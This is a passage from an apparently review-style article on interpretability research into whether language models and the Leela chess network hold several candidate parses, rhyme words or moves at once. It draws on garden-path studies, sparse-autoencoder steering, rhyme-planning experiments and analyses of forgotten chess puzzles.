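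Psycholinguists have argued for decades about whether a reader holds one parse or several in mind before reaching "was", a dispute that resembles the one over whether a monkey plans one reach or two. In serial theories, such as Lyn Frazier's, the reader builds one parse and revises it if it fails. In parallel theories, such as Daniel Jurafsky's, the reader keeps several ranked parses and drops the weakest. The dispute is hard to settle because both predict that people slow down at "was". In a serial theory they are building a new parse, and in a parallel theory they are recovering one that had ranked low.

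Brain scans give some support to the view that people consider several readings in parallel. In *Multipath parsing in the brain*, Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues (2024) used scans of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English and 35 listening in Chinese. They ran a parser over the text and calculated how unexpected each step was, using either the best parse or the best five at each word. The five-parse version matched the brain activity better in both languages. However, as with the scans of people preparing button presses, the scanner was too slow to rule out quick switching between single parses. The one-parse version was also not strictly serial, because it could return to a parse that had lost first place.

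### Why surprise does not reveal the number of parses

Garden-path sentences are also unexpected for language models, but much less so than for people. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested whether language models are less surprised than people because they hold more parses. The reading times come from 2,000 people, who read sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone fed the girl. People took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words than they did when "who was" was added before "fed" to remove the ambiguity. GPT-2's surprisal over such words rises by only about 4 bits.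 In ordinary text, people slow down by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, so GPT-2 predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

Researchers can't set the number of parses in GPT-2. Timkey and colleagues therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, models that build explicit parses as they read and aren't transformers. Such a model calculates the probability of the next word w by averaging over the parses s that it has kept:

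P(w) = Σₛ P(w | s) P(s)

Suppose the expected reading has a probability of 0.9 and the other reading has 0.1. The probability of "remained" is 0.0001 under the expected reading and 0.05 under the other. If the model keeps both readings, the word's overall probability is about 0.005, a surprisal of 7.6 bits. If the model has dropped the second reading, the probability is 0.0001, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Holding fewer parses should therefore make garden-path sentences more surprising.

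Timkey and colleagues varied the number of parses from 1 to 1,000. Limiting the number increased the extra surprisal, which peaked somewhere between two and ten parses, but not by nearly enough. With only one, the parse was often so poor that the unambiguous sentences were just as surprising. They then removed every parse with the correct reading from the 1,000, forcing the model into the wrong reading, and the predicted delays were still far too short.

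The main problem is that the models give "remained" too much probability even under the wrong reading, where it is ungrammatical. In the invented example, dropping a reading adds 5.7 bits of surprisal, or about 11 milliseconds. A delay of 300 milliseconds would take 150 bits, or a probability about 10⁴⁵ times lower. People probably also do something else, such as going back to reanalyse the sentence. Timkey and colleagues cite eye-tracking data in which surprisal accounts for the delay when readers don't look back, but greatly underestimates how often they do.

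Low surprisal is poor evidence that a language model held both readings, because surprisal can be almost as low in a model that holds only the wrong one. Better evidence has to come from the network's internal activity.

### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the two readings in Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Google's larger Gemma-2-2b. They reasoned that an ambiguous fragment should activate only one reading's features if the model holds just that reading, but should activate both object and subject features at "the bill" if it holds both.

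The study used 72 sentence fragments, 24 for each of three structures. For each structure, one possible next token indicated the reading most people expect, and "was" indicated the other.

| Fragment | Expected reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | He signed the bill (comma) | The bill begins a new clause ("was") |
| The guitarist knew the song | He knew the song (full stop) | He knew that the song was something ("was") |
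| The woman brought the mail | She brought it (full stop) | Someone brought it to her ("was") |

Pythia preferred the expected reading for the politician fragments. For the guitarist fragments, it preferred the other reading, which people also find easier. Hanna and Mueller excluded the third structure from most of their analysis because Pythia gave little probability to either of its next tokens.

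They then searched a sparse autoencoder's features for those that affect the preference, using an estimate of what would happen if they switched a feature off:

effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's activity, m is the probability of the expected token minus that of "was", and ∂m/∂a is how strongly m responds to a small change in a. This response was averaged over several levels of activity. In Pythia, the search found 65 features for the politician fragments and 155 for the guitarist fragments. Most detected a particular word, such as "the", but some features in the later layers responded to objects, subjects or the ends of clauses, which distinguish the two readings.

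In both structures, more than half of these later features were active for each reading, on average. Averaging alone can't explain this, though it could explain the activity of the monkeys' neurons. If each fragment had activated only one reading's features, the two shares would add up to at most 100 per cent, so at least some fragments must have activated features for both.

The selection of features is a bigger problem. An inactive feature has an estimated effect of zero, so the search could find only features that are active on at least some of the ambiguous fragments. A high share of active features is therefore partly a result of the selection. A fair control would be "After the politician rejected the bill", where the bill has to be the object. If the subject features were mostly inactive there, their activity after "signed" would be good evidence of a second reading.

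Hanna and Mueller made this comparison only with a second method, a probe trained to read the grammatical relation between two words. On ambiguous fragments, the probe gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last, where it worked poorly. It also gave the impossible reading some probability on most unambiguous fragments, so part of the probability it gave a second reading on ambiguous ones may be noise. The case probably passes the first test, reading several candidates on a single input, but the lack of this control for the first method makes that less certain.

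### Steering between the readings

To check that the features affect which reading Pythia prefers, Hanna and Mueller steered it towards the reading it had not preferred. For the politician fragments, they set the subject features at "bill" to 2.0 and the object features to zero, and moved the end of the clause back to "signed". The model then preferred "was". The opposite edit made it prefer the expected reading of the guitarist fragments. Changing an equal number of random features had no effect, and the results held on about 15,900 further sentences.

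These edits are strong evidence that the features affect the output, but weaker evidence that the network was already carrying the second reading as a candidate. A value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activity of such features on these fragments, and steering can introduce an answer that was not already present. Each edit also strengthened one reading while weakening the other, whereas the second test requires removing only the object reading and checking whether the network then outputs "was".

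In Gemma, weakening the preferred reading of the guitarist fragments did not clearly produce the other one. The probability of "was" fell to about one in a billion, while the probability of a full stop rose from 0.0005 to 0.4 per cent. Hanna and Mueller think other continuations probably became more likely than either. If the model held both readings in parallel, removing the preferred one should leave the other as the most likely.

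The features also reproduce the models' behaviour poorly. Hanna and Mueller measured this as faithfulness, which compares the preference m, now calculated from logits, in three versions of the model:

F = (m(selected features) − m(no features)) / (m(full model) − m(no features))

An F of 1 means the selected features alone reproduce the full model's preference. In Pythia, F was 0.20 for the guitarist fragments and 3.48 for the politician fragments. The 3.48 probably means the search missed many features that favour the expected reading. In Gemma, the values were 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The experiment therefore found some features that favour each reading, but not enough to show how the models weigh the two.

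### After the ambiguity is resolved

A reading can still influence people after they reject it. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar questions. Pythia scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but Gemma answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly for the guitarist structure and 71 per cent for the politician structure.

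They expected Gemma either to reuse its earlier features for subjects and objects, which would resemble repair, or to compute new ones, which would resemble reanalysis. They found little sign of either. The features that mattered for the questions almost never overlapped with the earlier ones (0 and 0.2 per cent), and editing the earlier features barely changed the answers. Many of the new features simply favoured "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to words such as "Certainly". The rejected reading seems to have little effect on Gemma's later answers, although the low faithfulness means the search could have missed features that represent it.

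A transformer can't revise its earlier states. Each state depends only on the words up to that point, so the state at "fed" stays the same after "smiled" arrives. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that the early states must therefore store every valid parse. They also argue that standard sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to finding these parses, because they treat the state at each word as independent of the others. Their method divides each state into a part predictable from earlier states and a part that is new.

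They tried both methods on Gemma-2-2b with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and the old are the boat's crew. The standard features grouped the words by the misleading reading, and the predictable part grouped them by the correct one. In the predictable part, the similarities between subject, verb and object were also nearly the same in 50 such sentences as in 50 controls like "The sailors man the boat". If this is right, the features that Hanna and Mueller used may understate the less obvious reading.

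But the early states don't have to store both parses, because the model can compute the structure at later positions from the earlier words. The predictable part also changes slowly from word to word, so neighbouring words may look similar in it regardless of the grammar. Nor do more similar states always produce more similar predictions. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the states of words such as "bear" in two contexts. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the typical distance between the two states fell from 0.63 in the middle layers to 0.42 in the late ones, while the predictions for the next word grew further apart. Lubana and colleagues did not edit either reading of their garden-path sentences, so their result adds little on the second test.

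### When the choice is made

The third test, which checks how late the network chooses an answer, is hard to apply to garden-path sentences. At the end of an ambiguous fragment, a good model should give some probability to both the comma and "was", and the next word in the text then resolves the ambiguity. Both readings may last until the output simply because the task never requires the network to discard one.

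Artificial languages make it easier to see how a network could narrow down parses within one forward pass. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small transformers on a made-up grammar to predict the last word of each sentence. The ideal method for this task starts with an inside pass, which works upwards from the words and calculates how well each possible phrase fits each stretch of text, including phrases that fit only by accident. An outside pass then uses the rest of the sentence to discount the accidental ones.

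Parley used probes and found a similar order in the trained networks. The middle layers held the most abstract structure, and the second half refined the prediction. This suggests that some parses could disappear late in the network. But the similarity is only between the network's general organisation and an algorithm, and a probe can't show that a discarded phrase ever affected the output.

*Parallel* can also mean working on many parts of a sentence at once. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) means this when it notes that transformers seem to use "some form of parallel parsing". A network can do that and still hold only one parse of the whole sentence. To avoid this confusion, Timkey and colleagues call the number of rival parses *parse multiplicity*.

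Ambiguous words show commitment more clearly, because a question about the word forces the model to pick one meaning. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 short prompts in which a speaker with a fishing rod sees a bank. They asked both "Is it a geographical feature?" and the opposite question, "Is it a financial institution?", and required both answers to be right. The model did very well on the plain prompts, but adding a few unrelated sentences made it much less accurate.

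Lepori and colleagues explain these errors as a race between two processes. Over successive layers, the state at "bank" incorporates the clue about fishing. Meanwhile, the positions in the question use the state at "bank" to compute the answer. If they use that state before it incorporates the clue, the model may answer as if "bank" meant a financial institution.

Three results support this. In the logit lens, right and wrong answers began to separate at around layer 20, about halfway through the network. Blocking attention to the clue reduced accuracy only when it was done in roughly the first half of the layers. Copying the state at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one helped the model answer more questions correctly. A pair counted as solved if any of the many layer combinations tested worked, which makes the method look more effective than it is, but repeated attempts with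 random noise helped far less.

The model therefore settles on an answer about halfway through its layers, before it has finished working out what the word means. In some of the failures, the correct meaning appears at "bank" in later layers, but the model no longer uses it when processing the question. A lens or probe could detect that meaning and make it look like a runner-up, even though it could not have changed the answer.

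## Rhyme words chosen before a line is written

Most of the candidates discussed so far are for the next token. Rhyming poetry lets researchers study candidates for a later word, because the rhyme word comes at the end of a line the model has not yet begun. The model could write word by word and search for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Or it could choose a rhyme first and write towards it, in which case the network has to carry the rhyme word, or several possible ones, while it outputs other words.

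Researchers had already found look-ahead in a network that plays chess, but the earlier evidence from language models came mostly from probes rather than interventions. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers set out to show that Claude chooses its rhymes at the last moment, but found that it plans ahead.

### How an attribution graph works

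Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they built an attribution graph, as they did for the pregnant patient's diagnosis.

As in that case, transcoder features replace the MLPs, which gives a more readable copy of the model. The transcoder for Claude has 30 million features and is a cross-layer one, meaning that each feature can contribute to several later layers. The copy is imperfect, so the graph includes error terms that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. The researchers also take the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then a simple product:

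contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 adds 1.5 to its target. The researchers work backwards from the output, discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attends to one word rather than another. It also describes the copy, not Claude itself, so every path in it is a hypothesis until an edit to the original model confirms it.

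### Two words at the line break

The path from "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", which is a token. Features active at "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude had written any of the second line. The forward pass at the line break produced "His", so neither rhyme word was a candidate for the next token.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether the position of an edit matters. At one token after another, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", injected a feature for "green" found in another poem, and measured how likely the edit was to change the last word of the line. Only the edit at the line break had an effect.

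They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a poem about rain, with "rabbit" injected, it ended the line in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

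The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit" instead. If the model chose a rhyme only at the end of the line, the middle should not have changed.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some of the planned words, or Claude doesn't always plan. So the experiment shows that Claude can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does.

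### Planning one word or holding several

Most of this evidence bears only on whether a model plans a word ahead, which is a separate question from whether it holds several words at once. The "green" experiment shows that a state at the line break can determine a word written several passes later. It suppresses "rabbit" and "habit" together, so it can't show whether they compete. The injected word was not a candidate beforehand, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't indicate how many words Claude was holding.

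Two findings are relevant to the claim that Claude held several words at once. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same position on the same input, and suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit". The suppression finding is one of the better results so far on the second test, which is whether removing the leading candidate promotes the runner-up. The edit came a line before the rhyme, so arithmetic at the output step can't explain the change, and Claude had to write different words to reach the new ending.

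Even so, "habit" may not have been a candidate at the line break. "Grab it" remains in the text, so a model that can no longer use "rabbit" could derive "habit" from it later. Suppressing both words without injecting a third would help to distinguish these possibilities. If "habit" then became a much rarer ending than when only "rabbit" is suppressed, its features at the line break must have contributed to the ending. The opposite test would be to suppress only "habit" and check that the line still ends in "rabbit".

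The result also does not imply that the two words inhibit each other, since the model may choose "habit" because "rabbit" has been removed, even if "habit" is no stronger than before. Lindsey and colleagues describe positive connections from the candidate words to the later features that promote "rabbit". If the "habit" features are among the sources of those connections, the two words partly support each other, perhaps because they sound similar.

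The timing is also only partly known. The choice of "like" suggests that "rabbit" already led by the fourth word of the line, well before Claude had to output it. But it doesn't establish whether "habit" ever led at the line break or, if it did, at which layer "rabbit" overtook it.

### A sound instead of a list of words

A network could also plan a rhyme without representing any particular word. A representation of the sound "-ight" would fit "night", "light" and "bright" equally well, just as a single state for "French city" would fit Paris and Lyon. The follow-up studies suggest that smaller models mostly plan this way.

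In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

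Their simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The article has to be "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When the researchers multiplied such features by five where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect shrank when they stopped the other features from responding, so the "accountant" features work partly through later features that choose the article. This is good evidence of planning one word ahead, though with only one planned word.

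Couplets gave a weaker result. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Late in the line, features that detect the approaching end of a line led it to attend back to "stayed" and retrieve its sound. The features for this sound represented a vowel or a final consonant rather than a specific word.

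Hanna and Ameisen tested the sound features at the end of the first line by suppressing them and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The edit also changed the middle of the second line, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, because a steered model given the original wording found it just as often. The models therefore planned the rhyme ahead but showed little backward planning, which would mean choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

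Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested specific words more directly. They used the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which fits both "night" and "light", and steered the models towards one word or the other at the line break. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B, smaller effects than those from steering between rhyming sounds. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. The test used one poem and derived its steering directions from a handful of examples, so it is weak evidence about how much larger a model has to be. But it is relevant to the claim about several words, because both candidates share a sound and steering can therefore change only the choice between them.

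### Steering 23 models

The main experiment by Maar and colleagues covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It needs no transcoder. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they used 85 first lines to calculate the average state at a chosen position. The steering direction is the difference between two groups:

s = 1.5 × (average state for new rhyme − average state for old rhyme)

Adding s to the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes normally did. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, occurring even in models with a billion parameters.

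The steering result alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a model writes without planning ahead and uses its state at "brick" only when it has to produce a rhyme. If the researchers have made that state resemble the state at a word like "pain", the model will still rhyme with "pain".

The words leading up to the rhyme provide better evidence. In one example, Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. Even without the first line, every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. In a separate test with questions, steering from an answer like "elephant" towards "whale" made all 23 models use "an" less and "a"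 more. The models therefore choose earlier words to fit the ending, though they may start doing so only a few words before it.

Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads produced most of this effect. They read from both the last word and the line break. In four examples, copying only their steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on the next token.

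### A rhyme that is readable but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of various sizes to see whether the rhyme is readable at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested the probes on 200 more.

As a control, the researchers compared how readable the rhyme was at the line break and at the first token of the new line. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, any advantage was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma-3, the line break had an advantage at every size, growing from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than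 guessing from word frequencies, so the result doesn't simply reflect a general ability to predict distant words.

Ma and Rui then took the state at one position in a couplet with a different rhyme and copied it into the original couplet. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the last word's state changed the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Copying the line break's state began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63 per cent of lines. The rhyme information seems to move from the word to the line break, mainly through five attention heads. Copying only what those heads had carried over from the last word still produced the other rhyme in 57 per cent of lines.

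In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the line break's state had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could detect the rhyme there. These models kept using the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have shown the same apparent plan in these two models as in Gemma-3-27B. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break.

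As with other patching results, even the positive one says little about runners-up, because the new rhyme came from a different run.

### The stress test on small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied Anthropic's suppress-and-inject test to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. No attribution graphs were available for these transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote.

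In one set of tests, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, after lines such as "She wandered in the dark about". Injecting "around" at the last token of the prompt raised the word's probability in Gemma 2 2B from about 5 in 100 million to 0.48. Injecting it at any line break had no effect. As in Claude, the injection worked at only one position, but here that position was right before the output, where an injection can raise the word's probability even if the model has not planned the rhyme.

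Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. Injecting "around" there made Gemma 2 2B start 703 of 720 lines with that word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The injection strongly affected the next word but didn't affect the rhyme.

These tests could have failed because the chosen features were wrong. To rule that out, Jacopin used activation patching, which needs no features. Each test used two poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the first poem's state at the line break with the second poem's, at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The rhyme moved to the second poem's sound in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the edit. A difference that small could easily be due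 to chance, and the design could have detected the new rhyme in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines.

The table compares the edits at the line break across studies.

| Model | Edit at the line break | Lines with the new ending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | inject a word | 70% | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | replace the state at the best layer | 63% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B | replace the state at one layer | near 0% | Ma and Rui |
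| Llama-3.1-70B | replace the state at one layer | near 0% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | replace the state at all layers | 0.9% (0.3% without the edit) | Jacopin |

This is strong evidence that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't refute the result for Claude, which Jacopin estimates to be a hundred to a thousand times larger. Planning grew stronger with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, and Gemma-3-27B does use the line break, so a failure in a much smaller model was likely even if Claude plans exactly as Lindsey and colleagues describe. Jacopin calls the finding a boundary condition. The patching test also covers only one of the four models, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely for a change to be detectable.

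The test would also miss a rhyming sound that Gemma 2 2B chose early and kept at the last word of the third line, because the patch left that word in place and later tokens could still attend to it. The test therefore excludes only a plan that depends on the line break.

### Early commitment that no layer corrects

An earlier study of two of these small models led to a broader claim about commitment. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in early layers, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. If this pattern were general, a lower-ranked answer could not overtake the top one late in the network.

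The first version of the study presented its rhyme results as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew that claim because the position that had an effect was the last token of the prompt, not the line break. The correction also reduced to a hypothesis Jacopin's conclusion that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. That conclusion rested on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyming more reliably than Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, but the two models also differ in training and design.

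The best evidence for early commitment comes from prompts about facts. Jacopin used 89 pairs of prompts and replaced the states at the subject's tokens in Llama 3.2 1B with those of another subject, four layers at a time. Replacing the states in the first four layers changed the model's answer in 22.5 per cent of tests, while replacing them in the last four changed none of 596 answers.

Jacopin concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler reading is that all the necessary information from the subject had reached the last position by then. The model could still have held several candidate answers at that position and chosen between them in the remaining layers. Layer 12 of 16 is also not especially early.

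Jacopin tested commitment in Gemma 2 2B more directly by trying to reverse it, injecting a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 at up to twice the original feature's strength. The output did not change, and neither did the attention of a head in layer 21 that had carried the rhyme. The head's attention could not have changed, because a change in layer 23 can't affect layer 21 in the same forward pass. The unchanged output is more informative, but it may only mean that the injected feature was a poor choice. In the stress test, replacing one injected feature with another increased the effect in one model from 3.5 times the baseline to almost 34,000 times. Jacopin also acknowledges that later layers may generally preserve whatever already dominates the residual stream, without a special mechanism for commitment.

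One of the study's own results fits poorly with the claim that the network makes a commitment that no layer corrects. Jacopin had Gemma 2 2B write ten couplets with all its layers and with some of them skipped. The complete model rhymed in 2 of the 10. It never rhymed without layers 22 to 25, but it rhymed in 8 when only the last two layers were skipped. Ten couplets are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the difference holds up, the last two layers were often overriding a rhyme that the network had already found.

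## A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Chess lets researchers look for late overrides in thousands of positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess, unlike language, has a closed list of candidates (the legal moves), and that a strong chess program can check how good each one is. A chess puzzle also has one clearly winning move. Multiple-choice questions share some of these advantages, but they require the network to attach a letter to its answer, whereas in chess the candidates are the moves themselves.

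The main evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an openly available chess engine. Leela normally uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to explore what could follow, then plays the move it has explored most. The studies described here mostly switch off the search and use only the policy network, which gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass.

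This network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own token position, and attention works in both directions between them. The score of an ordinary move from square i to square j depends only on the final states of those two squares:

logit(i → j) = sᵢ · tⱼ

Here sᵢ is the vector the network calculates for square i as a starting point, and tⱼ is the vector it calculates for square j as a destination.

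### Reading a move at every layer

The logit lens needs some adaptation for Leela. Unlike most language models, Leela rescales the residual stream after every addition, so each attention or MLP step has the form

h′ = norm(αh + F(h))

where α is a fixed number, about 2.34. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a middle layer by setting F to zero in all later layers while keeping the rescaling. They then applied the output step to all 64 squares. They avoided a tuned lens because its training would tend to hide disagreements with the final output.

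To check the readings, they had the layers play chess against one another. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Move read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2,268 |

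The readings are evidently meaningful, since the ratings rise steadily with depth. But layer 10 plays far worse than the full network, so it can also rank the right move first for a bad reason. For example, a layer biased toward captures will solve many puzzles whose answer is a capture.

### Reordering without narrowing

If the network started with many candidates and gradually eliminated them, its probabilities should become more concentrated with depth. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many moves and low when one move has nearly all of it:

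H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

If three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.3 bits. Concentrating the probability on the first move, to give 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, lowers the entropy to 0.5 bits. Reordering the original probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 keeps the entropy at 1.3 bits, although a different move is now the most likely.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the median entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, but the ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, then quickly came to resemble it. The same was true when the researchers counted only moves that had reached the top five at some layer, so the reordering wasn't limited to bad moves. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network reorganises its preferences instead of gradually sharpening them.

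This is good evidence against steady elimination as a general account of Leela. But entropy can still change from layer to layer in individual positions when the median stays constant. In one solved puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice led with 27 per cent at layer 6, lost the lead to a queen check at layer 9 and to a rook move at layer 12, then rose sharply at the end to 88 per cent.

### Forgotten puzzles

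Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle if the network ranks the right move first at some middle layer but not at the output. From about 900,000 puzzles, they selected difficult ones that a weaker network would probably get wrong. They also required the full network to favour each of the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed similar filters.

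In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, where the player gives up material for a larger gain. Over three-quarters of the right first moves are captures, and a similar share are checks. The network instead plays a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of these puzzles.

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final MLP, the network's last step, must have lowered it. The right move ranks first at the end of layer 13 in only 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles, so the last attention step apparently raises it to first place in some positions just before the MLP lowers it again.

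The last layer corrects more of these positions than it spoils. Among the 23,601 solved puzzles, the right move leads at layer 13 in only 76.7 per cent, so the last layer corrects about 5,500. It spoils about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. Looking only at forgotten puzzles selects the cases where a generally useful correction goes wrong.

Leela also has a value head, a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained these ratings by making each move on the board and running the network again, so the ratings show that Leela can recognise a good position once it is on the board. They are little evidence that the original forward pass had found the win, because the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6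 per cent in the original position, compared with 75.6 per cent after the right move.

### Whether the network had looked ahead

Better evidence comes from experiments on look-ahead, which is the use of information about future moves to choose the current one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues first found look-ahead in Leela, using about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They count moves by both players, so the third move is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

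The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that weakened the right move. They then copied the network's internal state for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. At layer 10, replacing the state for the square where the piece would land on the third move lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

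One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this single link to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, because they saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line when it failed. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat weaker effects. The probe reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 85.9 per cent of the puzzles suitable for patching, replacing the state at the third move's destination reduced support for the right move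 more than nearly all replacements at random squares did.

But look-ahead can be present without being the reason the right move led. To test whether it was, the researchers cut the link in L12H12 in 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move led at layer 13. The right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the other links in that head instead. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the share to 44.4 per cent.

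So in a substantial share of these puzzles, the right move would not have led without look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues reasonably call the figures lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. But the remaining puzzles could equally include many where a simple preference for captures and checks happened to be right. The claim that Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore well supported for some forgotten puzzles but unproven for the rest.

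### A preference for safety

To explain why the network drops these moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer prefers. They used the evaluation formulas of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which give separate scores for features such as the safety of the king. For a feature c, the preference of layer l is the average change that its moves would bring about:

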